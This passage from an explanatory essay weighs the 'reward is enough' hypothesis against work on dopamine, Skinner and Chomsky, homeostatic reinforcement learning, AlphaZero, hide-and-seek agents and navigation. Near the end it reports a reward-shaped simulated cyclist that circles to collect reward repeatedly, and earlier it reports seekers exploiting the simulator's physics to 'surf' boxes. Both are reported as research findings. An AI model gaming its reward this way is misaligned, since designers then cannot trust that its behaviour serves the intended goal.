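Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V is the total future reward the animal expected a moment ago, V′ is the total it expects now, and γ (gamma) is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose that a light comes on at an unpredictable time and juice worth 10 follows, and let γ be 1. At first the monkey expects nothing from the light, so the error when the juice arrives is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. If the monkey corrects its expectation by half of each error, it expects 5 the next time, then 7.5, and eventually nearly 10. The juice now causes almost no error, because 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The light causes an error of 0 + 10 − 0 = 10 instead, since it is the first sign that juice is coming. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −10. Dopamine neurons followed this pattern, with bursts of activity for positive errors and pauses for negative ones.

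Recent experiments contradict the simplest version of the theory, in which all dopamine neurons broadcast the same number to the rest of the brain. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to choose between two actions based on a sound. In one part of the striatum, a region that helps to select actions, dopamine reflected how unexpected the mouse's own action was, a quantity called the action prediction error. If the circuit predicts a left turn with 60% probability and the mouse turns left, the error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the turn has become a habit, predicted with 95% probability, the error is only 0.05. The error doesn't depend on whether the turn leads to a reward. By manipulating this dopamine signal, the researchers showed that it strengthens whatever the mouse repeatedly does after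 a given sound.

So mice have a training signal that is not based on reward. But Greenstreet and colleagues found that this signal could not teach the task on its own, because it would strengthen wrong turns as readily as right ones. Ordinary reward prediction errors first lead the mouse to the right action, and action prediction errors then help make that action a stable habit.

Other differences between dopamine neurons are easier to reconcile with a single reward. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) found neurons in mice that discount future rewards at different rates. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1, and with γ at 0.5 it counts as 2.5. An animal with both kinds of neuron can work out when a reward is coming as well as how large it is. Lee, Sagiv and colleagues (2024) proposed that individual neurons calculate the prediction error for different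 features of a situation, such as the animal's position or speed. On this account, one reward can produce many different signals, so neurons that learn about the same juice may behave differently. The account does not cover a finch's dopamine, which responds to a well-sung note when there is no juice.

### Talking for a reward

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to explain language, too, as learned from reward. A child who says "milk" gets milk, and so asks for it again. A child who says "dog" when there is a dog gets approval, and so goes on naming things. He expected that more elaborate speech could be explained the same way, by the situations in which people talk and the rewards they have received.

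In his 1959 review of Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky also objected that Skinner had stretched the idea of reward too far. In a laboratory, a reward is something an experimenter can count, such as a food pellet. Skinner also applied the idea to the satisfaction of people who talk to themselves and of writers who imagine readers in the distant future. Chomsky argued that calling such people "reinforced" adds nothing to saying that they like what they are doing. He also pointed out that children pick up much of their language by listening, without anyone carefully rewarding them, and can understand and produce sentences they have never heard.

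Parents' behaviour supports part of this criticism. In the AIhub interview, Hanson describes a mother who corrects "we go to the store" to "we went to the store", but the child repeats the mistake. Many parents do not correct such mistakes at all. Brown and Hanlon reported in 1970 that parents approved of what their children said mainly when it was true, whether or not it was grammatical. If that approval was the children's reward, it should have taught them to be truthful but not to speak grammatically.

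Silver and colleagues accept that their view of language goes back to behaviourism, Skinner's school of psychology. They say their view differs because an agent may build and use internal state, meaning information it keeps from earlier experience. Sutton makes the same point to Hanson, saying that behaviourists would not talk about what goes on inside, which is almost all that AI researchers study. Glukhov thinks the reward-is-enough hypothesis nevertheless overlaps substantially with radical behaviourism, Skinner's own version.

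Internal state does answer some of Chomsky's objections. A squirrel may dig under a tree today and ignore the same tree tomorrow because it remembers that it has emptied the hole. In the same way, two people can look at one painting and make different remarks because they know different things. An agent with internal state can also combine words in ways it has never heard. (Skinner did in fact accept that people have private thoughts, but treated them as more behaviour to be explained rather than as causes.)

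The many benefits of language that Silver and colleagues describe do not include a clear reward for correct grammar. They include understanding a warning, sending a dog to fetch something, and negotiating for food. These are good reasons to communicate, but a child who says "we go to the store yesterday" is easy to understand and loses very little by the mistake. Sounding like everyone else may be rewarding in itself, or children may learn grammar by predicting what other people will say. Neither explanation is among the benefits that Silver and colleagues list.

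Reward during life also cannot explain which animals learn to talk. A puppy and a baby in the same house both get food and affection for responding to words, and the puppy may even be quicker to learn what "fetch" means. But only the baby goes on to speak in sentences, because it was born with a different brain.

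## Where do an animal's rewards come from, and are they one or many?

In the theory of learning from reward, the environment supplies the reward, as when a program learning to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man receives the points it scores. In nature, nothing outside an animal scores its actions, so the animal has to work out for itself how good each result is. A squirrel that eats a hazelnut gets a taste, a texture and, some time later, a fuller stomach, and its brain has to turn these into a reward. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, call this mismatch between theory and nature the "reward paradox".

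Silver and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting the body as part of the environment, so hunger technically reaches the agent from outside. Juechems and Summerfield accept that the brain has dedicated circuits for needs such as hunger and fatigue, but they find it harder to treat a mood or a moral conviction as part of the environment. Yet both can change a reward, since a hamburger is worth less to somebody who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025), in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, argue that even the reward of food depends on more than taste, because digestion produces the signal that keeps food rewarding, without the eater being aware of it.

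Selection presumably favoured squirrels that found nuts rewarding over those that found gravel rewarding. But if selection favours whatever increases fitness, it is not obvious why squirrels get hungry instead of receiving a reward for each surviving descendant.

### Why fitness makes a poor reward

Cosmides and Tooby argue in *Origins of domain specificity* (1994) that no animal could learn from its own fitness. Fitness depends on how many copies of an animal's genes reach later generations, so an action's effect on fitness appears long after the animal had to choose, and often after its death.

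Their best example is helping relatives. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours helping a relative only when

C < r × B

Here C is the reproductive success the helper loses, B is what the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related, which is ½ for full siblings. Suppose a woman would lose 3 units by helping her brother and he would gain 4. Since 3 is more than ½ × 4, selection favours women who refuse. She could not learn this rule from anything she saw, and her family would teach her a different one. Her mother is equally related to both children, so selection favours mothers who urge help whenever C is less than B, as it is here. It favours brothers who ask for help whenever ½C is less than B. Selection can produce the right rule, because it acts on differences in the results of inborn dispositions across many lives.

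Cosmides and Tooby add that what counts as success differs from one part of life to another. People should avoid sex with close relatives but should not avoid helping them, so a general lesson about relatives would be wrong in one of these cases. A learner with no built-in guidance would also have too many possible actions to consider. They conclude that the mind must contain many specialised mechanisms.

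The point about time is convincing, but it only rules out fitness as the signal an animal learns from. Selection could still produce a general learner with a few internal rewards that usually go along with fitness, such as sweet tastes and warmth, and that learner would never need to observe its fitness. Different standards of success don't require separate learning mechanisms either, since a single reward signal can be negative for sex with a brother and positive for sharing food with him. Cosmides and Tooby themselves accept that some mechanisms may be general, provided that specialised ones surround them.

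This reply doesn't answer all of their argument. Relatedness can't be seen, so a reward for helping a brother has to depend on some clue to who is a brother. Similarly, a baby can rely on the clue that whoever nurses it is probably its mother. A general learner with well-chosen rewards therefore still depends on specialised knowledge, which is contained in the rewards.

### A search for the best reward

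Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used simulations to find out which internal rewards selection should favour. (Singh later co-wrote *Reward is enough*.) They kept fitness separate from reward and searched for good rewards as follows:

1. They chose an agent with a fixed way of learning, and defined its fitness as the number of meals it ate in its life.
2. They chose a possible reward, which assigned a number to each condition the agent could be in, such as hungry and thirsty.
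3. The agent lived many lives, each in an environment drawn at random, and learned from that reward alone.
4. They averaged its fitness over these lives.
5. They repeated this for thousands of possible rewards and picked the one with the highest average fitness.

One set of environments was a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners differed from life to life. A meal added 1 to the agent's fitness and a drink added nothing. However, a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink its thirst returned within about ten steps on average. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards over lives of 75,000 steps. The best was:

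| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Has just eaten | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row mattered most. In that row, being thirsty reduced the reward by 0.04. Agents with this reward ate more than agents with any reward based on fitness alone, which gave one value for a meal and another for everything else. Every reward that did better than the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. But when the penalty was too large, the agents spent so much time avoiding thirst that they ate too little.

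Rewarding an agent for something other than meals leads it to eat more meals, probably because these agents learned slowly. Like the simplest reward learner in a maze, they passed the value of food back only one step at a time. A drink leads to reward only after a walk to the food, so an agent rewarded for meals alone takes a long time to learn that drinking is worthwhile. With a penalty for thirst, drinking improves the reward immediately.

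### Play and curiosity

In another set of environments, food was inside two boxes. After opening a box, the agent had one step to eat before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not raise its fitness during that time. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 rewards. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box had just been opened and −0.05 otherwise, so the agent opened empty boxes for the first half of its life, much as a young animal plays. When food appeared, it already knew where the boxes were and how to open them. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to learn this from scratch. They also tended to wait beside one box until it closed, while agents with the best reward overall ran between the boxes and ate from both.

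Singh and colleagues found a much larger effect in a later experiment. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. It could see a worm only when it was on the same square, and each time it ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The bird learned a model of this small world and used it to plan, but it wrongly assumed that its current observation contained everything relevant. It therefore expected food in places where it had found food before. The rewards had the form

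reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. If b is positive, the bird gets more reward for doing things it has not done recently. The results over 10,000 steps were:

| Reward | a | b | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
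| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck and did far worse than one that moved at random. With the best reward, the bird earned about 0.49 for an action it had last taken two steps earlier and 0.98 for one it had last taken 100 steps earlier, so it kept searching all three corridors. The small reward for eating was still necessary, because without it the bird would have had no reason to eat the worms it found.

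In these simulations, the best reward makes up for what the agent lacks. If the agents in the boxes world had lived long enough to learn the best behaviour, a reward for eating would have been enough. The bird could not see the worms and had a faulty model, so it needed a permanent reward for exploring. Sorg, Singh and Lewis claim more generally, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of limited agents. Singh and colleagues also quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who concluded that somebody who fully understood how the world works would do best to care only about the number of their descendants, but that anybody else does better by also valuing intermediate steps such as eating and having sex.

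The searches have two limits. Singh and colleagues decided in advance what a reward could depend on, so the search only set how much to reward curiosity, which they had already included as an option. The fitness-based rewards were also among the candidates, so the best reward could not have done worse than they did. The useful findings are how much better the best reward did and what kind of reward it was.

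Animals seem to have rewards like these. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. The appeal of exploring does not fade when food stops following it, as it would if the animals had learned to like exploring because it had led to food. Children also explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring brings other rewards.

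The simulations show how a single objective can produce several specialised goals. The researchers selected rewards only by how many meals the agents ate, yet the best rewards also favoured drinking, opening boxes and trying something new. The rewards reflected what was true in every environment, such as food being in boxes, and the agents learned what varied, such as which corners the boxes were in. So the single objective explains why the agents had these goals, but an agent that learned from that objective alone would have done worse.

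### Hunger and thirst as a distance

The simulated agents had several goals, but each received its reward as one number at a time. Real animals have to regulate food, water, salt, temperature and much else, and it is less clear that one number can represent all of these. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposes a way to do this. It builds on the psychologist Clark Hull's argument in the 1940s that animals learn whatever reduces their needs.

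Each bodily quantity, such as water or blood sugar, has a set point, the level that is best for the animal. The animal's drive D is its distance from all its set points together:

D = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of one quantity, s₁ is its set point, and n and m are numbers that determine how shortages combine. If both are 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. The reward is the amount by which D falls:

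reward = D before − D after

Suppose that a squirrel is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water. Its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. A unit of food reduces this to √(4 + 16), or about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. A unit of water reduces it to √(9 + 9), or about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76, so the squirrel should drink. The same calculation for other shortages gives:

| Short of food by | Short of water by | Reward for one unit of food | Reward for one unit of water |
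|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

A squirrel that drinks when it isn't thirsty moves away from its set point, so the reward is negative. Thirst also makes food less rewarding, because the same meal reduces the squirrel's distance from its set point by less when it is also short of water. Yoshida and colleagues report that researchers have observed this competition between needs in animals. The formula also favours a balanced diet. If a squirrel is 4 units short of both food and water, one unit of each gives a reward of 1.41, while two units of food give 1.18.

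This approach deals with the reward paradox for bodily needs, since the brain can compute the reward from the state of the body. It also gives an agent a reason to stop eating when it is full, which a fixed reward for each piece of food does not. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) reports that a simple reward for capturing food did not lead agents to keep their bodies in balance in earlier simulations by Yoshida and others.

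Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points, provided that later rewards count for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, the total reward over a long life is

D at the start − (1 − γ) × (sum of all later values of D, with the same weighting)

The starting distance is fixed, so the animal can raise its total only by reducing the later distances. If γ is 1, the second part disappears and the method fails. A squirrel whose distance falls from 5 to 0 earns 5. One whose distance rises from 5 to 9 and then falls to 0 earns −4 + 9, which is also 5, although it may have come close to dying. With γ at 0.9, the first squirrel still earns 5 but the second earns only −4 + 0.9 × 9 = 4.1.

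The theory also explains why animals act before they need anything. Keramati and Gutkin describe an older experiment in which animals received an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after the same signal every day. Over eight days, their temperature gradually stopped falling. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same, because warming up early kept its temperature closer to the set point overall.

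It is less clear how far the theory extends. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also form set points for financial stability, professional status and moral worth. But researchers can infer a person's shortage of moral worth only from what the person says and does, whereas they can measure how much water a mouse lacks before offering it a drink. Without an independent measure, they could invent a set point to fit any behaviour. A shortage of food or water also does not explain why a rat would cross an electrified grid to look around. Yoshida and colleagues suggest combining the theory with separate rewards for exploration.

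### What a weighted sum leaves out

*Scalar reward is not enough*, by Vamplew and eleven colleagues, accepts that evolution has a single objective but argues that animals need several rewards at once. A scalar reward is a single number, while a vector reward is a list of numbers, such as one for food and one for water. Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew and colleagues reply that under such a combination, some good compromises between objectives cannot score highest, whatever the weights.

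Suppose that a squirrel has to choose one of three ways of life, which bring these amounts of food and water:

| | Food | Water | Sum with equal weights | Smaller amount | Distance from a set point of 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay by the oak | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Live halfway | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Stay by the pond | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose a squirrel can live by an oak, where it gets 10 units of food and no water, by a pond, where it gets 10 units of water and no food, or halfway between them, where it gets 4 units of each. It can survive only by living halfway. If food has weight w and water has weight 1 − w, the oak is worth 10w, the halfway point 4 and the pond 10(1 − w). The oak is worth at least 5 when w is at least one half, and the pond is worth more than 5 when w is less than one half, so no weights make living halfway the best option. On a graph of food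 against water, the halfway point lies below the straight line that joins the other two.

However, the two columns on the right also give each life a single number, and the halfway life ranks first in both. One column uses the smaller of the two amounts, which is 4 for the halfway life and 0 for the others, and the other uses the distance formula. The example therefore shows a limit of adding up weighted amounts, not of using single numbers. The example also assumes that the squirrel must choose one way of life. If it could split its time equally between the oak and the pond, it would get 5 of each, which is better than 4 of each on any sensible measure.

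Vamplew and colleagues also argue that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, so one signal could not cover both. This argument is less convincing, because a single number can fall sharply when a squirrel is hurt and slowly as it gets hungry.

They have a better argument about changing needs. An agent that receives food and water as separate signals can learn where the water is while it is only hungry, and use this knowledge as soon as it gets thirsty. An agent that stores only how rewarding each place has been can't do this. In 2013 the neuroscientists Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge showed that rats have this flexibility. Their rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of extremely salty water, which they disliked, and they kept away from it. The researchers then made the rats short of salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it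 and nibbled it, though they had never tasted salt while short of it. If the rats had stored only a single value for the lever, it would have been negative and they would have kept away, so they must also have remembered that the lever meant salt.

The distance formula is compatible with this result, because salt brings a positive reward to an animal that lacks it. But the rats had to know what they would get as well as how good it had been. A single reward can therefore rank the outcomes an animal faces, though the animal still needs to learn about food, water and salt separately.

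### Which goals can a reward express?

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues sets five conditions on a goal's preferences among histories, including gambles between histories. Besides completeness, these are:

- Transitivity: a squirrel that prefers acorns to hazelnuts and hazelnuts to pine cones must prefer acorns to pine cones.
- Independence: if it prefers acorns to hazelnuts, it must also prefer an even chance of acorns or nothing to an even chance of hazelnuts or nothing.
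- Continuity: if one outcome is best, another worst and a third in between, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the one in between.
- Temporal indifference: when the same event comes before two different histories, it must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that event.

*Scalar reward is not enough* mentions a kind of goal that breaks continuity, in which one objective always comes before another. Suppose that a squirrel puts safety from hawks ahead of any amount of food. It would rather go hungry in its nest than accept even a tiny chance of meeting a hawk, however much food it might find. No gamble between a feast and a hawk is then exactly as good as going hungry, so no single number can express the squirrel's goal. But a squirrel like that would starve, so selection is unlikely to produce one. (Vamplew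 and colleagues also have safety reasons for giving machines several objectives.)

Independence rules out a different mistake. Suppose a squirrel tries to maximise the smaller of its average food and average water. A life by the oak provides 10 units of food and no water, and a life by the pond provides 10 units of water and no food, so the squirrel values each at 0. If a coin toss decides between them, its average food and average water are both 5, so it values the coin toss at 5, even though it will die of thirst or hunger. If it instead takes the smaller amount in each possible life and then averages those amounts, it values the coin toss at 0, as it should.

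A goal that meets the first four conditions, including completeness, gives every history a score, and the agent can receive each rise in that score as its reward. For example, if a squirrel's score is the smaller of its nut and drink totals, a squirrel that has had 3 nuts and 1 drink scores 1. Another drink would raise its score to 2, for a reward of 1, but another nut would bring no reward. The drawback is that the reward depends on everything the squirrel has eaten and drunk so far.

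Temporal indifference removes this dependence on the past, so the reward depends only on the latest observation and action. The smaller total does not meet this condition if the squirrel observes only nuts and drinks. A nut alone scores 0, as does a drink alone, so each would have to bring a reward of 0. A nut followed by a drink would then bring a total reward of 0, but it scores 1.

Hunger and thirst track what the squirrel has eaten and drunk, so an agent that can sense them doesn't have to remember every meal. The distance formula uses these signals. Whether a simple reward can express a goal therefore depends partly on what the agent can observe about its own body.

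### One learner or a team

An animal with several needs has only one body, so at some point its brain has to decide which need comes first. It could combine the needs into one reward and learn from that, or learn about each need separately and combine the results only when it chooses an action. Byrnes's objection to a single reward, that different circuits in a songbird need different signals, favours separate learning.

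Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared the two designs. They simulated a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The agent had an internal level for each resource. Each level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5, and fell by 0.004 at every step. Staying near one resource would fill one level while the other three ran down. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps to learn, and could see only the squares next to it.

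One design was a single neural network whose reward came from the distance formula for all four needs. The other was a group of four smaller networks, with about as many adjustable connections in total. Each smaller network received the same observations but a reward for only one need. At every step, each estimated how good each move would be for its need, and the agent usually made the move with the highest total across the four networks. Suppose the food network rates moving left 5 and moving right 1, while the water network rates them 0 and 3. The totals are 5 and 4, so the agent moves left.

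The team relied much less on random exploration than the single network did. Learning programs usually start by acting at random to discover what is available, and Dulberg and colleagues varied this period from 1 step to 10,000. The single network did better the longer the period lasted, but the team did as well as the best single networks even with almost no random period. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the four networks explore for one another. When the food network determines where the agent goes, the agent reaches places that the water network would not have led it to, and the water network learns about them too.

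The team also coped better than the single network with a sudden change. Halfway through the agents' lives, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the networks had encountered. The team kept regulating the other three needs, while the single network's control of them became much worse and did not clearly recover. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), the fuller study that followed, suggests that these advantages may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves".

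The experiment is good evidence that separate rewards can help an agent learn, at least in a small artificial world. It does not show that the needs have no common measure, because Dulberg and colleagues judged both designs by one number, the average total distance from the four set points, and the agent with separate rewards chose its moves by adding up four estimates.

The formula for the drive may also have caused part of the single network's trouble. The researchers set n to 4 and m to 2, so the drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the deviations. An agent that corrected a shortage of 1 in its only unmet need would get a reward of 1. With another level stuck 15 above its set point, the same improvement reduces the drive from √(15⁴ + 1) to √(15⁴), which is a reward of only about 0.002. The stuck level would have made the single network's rewards for the other three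 needs very small, while the team's separate rewards for those needs stayed the same. A fairer test would give a single network the sum of the team's four rewards. The sum would still be one number, but a level that never changed would add nothing to it and could not shrink the rewards for the other needs.

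## What have machines learned from a single reward, and what did other training signals add?

Engineers can test reward-based explanations of intelligence more directly than biologists can. They can read a machine's reward in its program, list everything else they gave the machine, and train it again without one of those things.

### Chess from wins, draws and losses

AlphaZero is the leading example in *Reward is enough*. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained AlphaZero at chess by having it play against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They supplied the rules, a method of searching ahead and about 5,000 processors to generate games. After four hours of training, it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion program that judged positions by features people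 had chosen. In a 100-game match, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

In each position, AlphaZero's neural network gives an estimate v of the final result and a probability p for each legal move. The program then searches ahead, using the network to judge the positions it reaches, and arrives at better probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z, training changes the network to reduce

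(z − v)² − (sum over all moves of π × log p)

plus a small penalty for very strong connections. If the network estimated 0.2 and the program won, the first part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, so training raises the estimate. The second part is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search.

Only the first part contains the result of the game. The second trains the network to copy the search, which the designers wrote. The search relies on v, so the results of games still influence which moves the network learns to rate highly. But even this unusually pure case of learning from reward had a training target besides the reward.

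AlphaZero also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by the same method, but it needed a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero is therefore evidence for a general learning method, not for a single agent with general abilities.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Nothing in AlphaZero's reward mentions queens, threats or the safety of the king. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether its network had developed such concepts anyway. They looked for each concept in four steps:

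1. They fed the network about 100,000 positions from human games and recorded the activity of its units.
2. They calculated the concept's value in each position, such as how freely the pieces could move.
3. They found the weighted sum of the units' activity that best predicted this value.
4. They tested the sum on 30,000 new positions. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant no better than guessing.

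Most of these predictions were poor with an untrained network, but many improved quickly after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In a longer, earlier version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report a score above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall judgement of a position. The network also contained information about whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move, so it looked ahead to some extent even without the search.

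The results for piece values fit the reward-is-enough hypothesis especially well. AlphaZero gets no reward for capturing a queen unless the capture helps it win the game. But when McGrath and colleagues calculated how much each kind of piece added to the network's estimate of the result, the values settled close to those that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns. The network learned the value of pieces first, and the importance of king safety and mobility later in training.

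Researchers may be able to predict a concept from the network's activity even if the network doesn't use it. If the king is usually exposed when the queen is in danger, a sum that tracks exposed kings will also predict endangered queens. To find out which concepts the network uses, researchers would have to change its activity and see whether AlphaZero chose different moves. Some concepts, particularly those about pawns, were also hard to find.

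The reward did not determine everything AlphaZero learned, either. In a common opening called the Ruy Lopez, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times with the same reward, rules and method but different random starting points, and the networks gave one of these replies probabilities of 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%. If the two replies are equally good, AlphaZero learned to play one of them because it was rewarded for winning, but which one it preferred was a matter of chance.

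A reward might also lead to ideas that people have no name for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards.

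The experiment was small and had no comparison group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves. Still, one of the ideas was to give up the queen for a lasting advantage in position, which contradicts what most players learn. A researcher training a program on a list of known chess skills would probably not have included it.

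### Hide-and-seek

Chess players never need to make anything. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put teams of simulated agents in a play area with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. An agent that strayed too far received −10, and no agent received anything for touching an object. For the first 40% of each game the seekers could not move, and nobody received a reward. The agents went through six stages:

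1. Seekers chased hiders, who ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
4. Ten million games later, hiders took the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there before building.
5. After 380 million games in all, seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and "surfed" on it to the shelter. The simulated physics allowed an agent to move a box while standing on top of it.
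6. Hiders locked every box before building.

The reward was the same at every stage, but the other team, which is part of each agent's environment, changed. Seekers had no use for a ramp until hiders built shelters. The variety of the play areas mattered too. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and always used the same layout and number of boxes, the agents reached only two stages.

The designers supplied much more than the reward. Agents could grab or lock an object with a single action, and they received a list of the positions and sizes of visible objects instead of an image. During training, the part of the program that estimated future reward had information about the whole play area, including what was hidden from the agent. Without this help, agents trained with the same amount of computing never progressed beyond using ramps.

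Baker and colleagues tracked tool use in hide-and-seek by measuring how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. They also tested these agents on five new tasks, alongside agents with no earlier training and agents that had only explored. The hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better than both groups at three tasks, such as putting boxes on marked spots. But they learned to build a shelter around a post slightly more slowly than the agents with no earlier training, despite having built shelters in millions of games. The reward had produced skilful behaviour in hide-and-seek but much less general ability to build.

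In 2021 DeepMind's XLand project tried to produce agents with more general abilities by training them on about 700,000 different games. The agents could then play some games they had not trained on, including forms of hide-and-seek.

### Maps without sight

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied a single ability, navigation, more closely in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. Their agents had to reach a point such as "5 metres north and 2 metres west" in simulated copies of real houses. The agents knew where this point was and how far they had moved and turned, but they could not see or feel the walls. They used a general-purpose network with a memory and nothing resembling a map in its design. After about two billion steps of practice, they reached the goal in 95% of trials in houses they had never entered. Agents with no memory from one step to the next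 almost always failed.

To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied it from an agent that had just reached its goal into a second blind agent at the starting point. The second agent, which had practised using such memories, took shortcuts. It scored 85% for efficiency, where 100% is the shortest possible route, compared with 63% for the first agent. The memory helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start. They also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the memory alone. The open floor in its plans had a 32.5% overlap with the real open floor, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained agent that had followed the same path.

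The map also depended on whether the agent needed one. Agents that practised in only one house, always with the same coordinates, memorised its routes, and they always succeeded there and always failed elsewhere. In agents with a depth camera, Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of a map, perhaps because those agents had an easier way to avoid walls. A reward explanation predicts this pattern, as with the squirrels that need a memory for ten nuts but not for ninety. However, failing to extract a map from a network does not prove that it has none.

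The reward that Wijmans and colleagues used contained a lot of information, although they write that the agents had "nothing other than a reward for making progress towards a goal". At each step, the reward was the number of metres by which the agent had shortened its walking distance to the goal, minus 0.001 for the time taken. Stopping at the goal added 2.5. To calculate the walking distance, the simulator needed a complete map of the house. The agents never saw this map, but an agent that entered a dead end during training lost points at once, even if it was getting closer to the goal in a straight line.

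### A score that leads into dead ends

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley used a less helpful score in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). Small neural networks steered simulated robots through a hard maze, and a program modelled on natural selection copied and varied the best networks over many generations. In one version, the program scored each network by how close its robot finished to the goal in a straight line. The maze had dead ends near the goal, so a robot stuck in one scored better than a robot on the right path with a long way still to go. The program solved the maze in only 3 of 40 attempts with this score, and in 4 when it chose networks at random.

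Another version ignored the goal and favoured robots that finished far from where earlier robots had finished. It solved the maze in 39 of 40 attempts. Once many robots had ended up in the dead ends, finishing there was no longer new, so the search favoured robots that finished elsewhere.

The first version missed the behaviour that would have scored highest, like the squirrel that learns neither to bury nuts nor to remember them. Selecting harder for a misleading score would not have helped, which is a clear reason for caution about the conjecture that powerful learners will acquire abilities by pursuing reward.

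Searching for novelty also has a weakness, since somebody has to decide what counts as new. Lehman and Stanley judged novelty only by where robots finished. When they opened the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places outside, and the method lost most of its advantage. Baker and colleagues had similar trouble with agents trained to explore. The agents moved boxes a great deal when only the boxes' positions counted towards novelty, but hardly moved them when everything counted, including speeds and angles.

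Later researchers combined the two approaches. Go-Explore, a program that Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021, records the situations it has reached, returns to promising ones and explores from there. It far exceeded earlier scores in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are so rare that many programs that learned from reward had scored almost nothing.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

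When rewards are rare, designers often add smaller ones along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The added rewards can teach unintended behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal by rewarding it for getting closer. Because they did not penalise it for riding away, it learned to circle near the start and collect the reward again on each lap.

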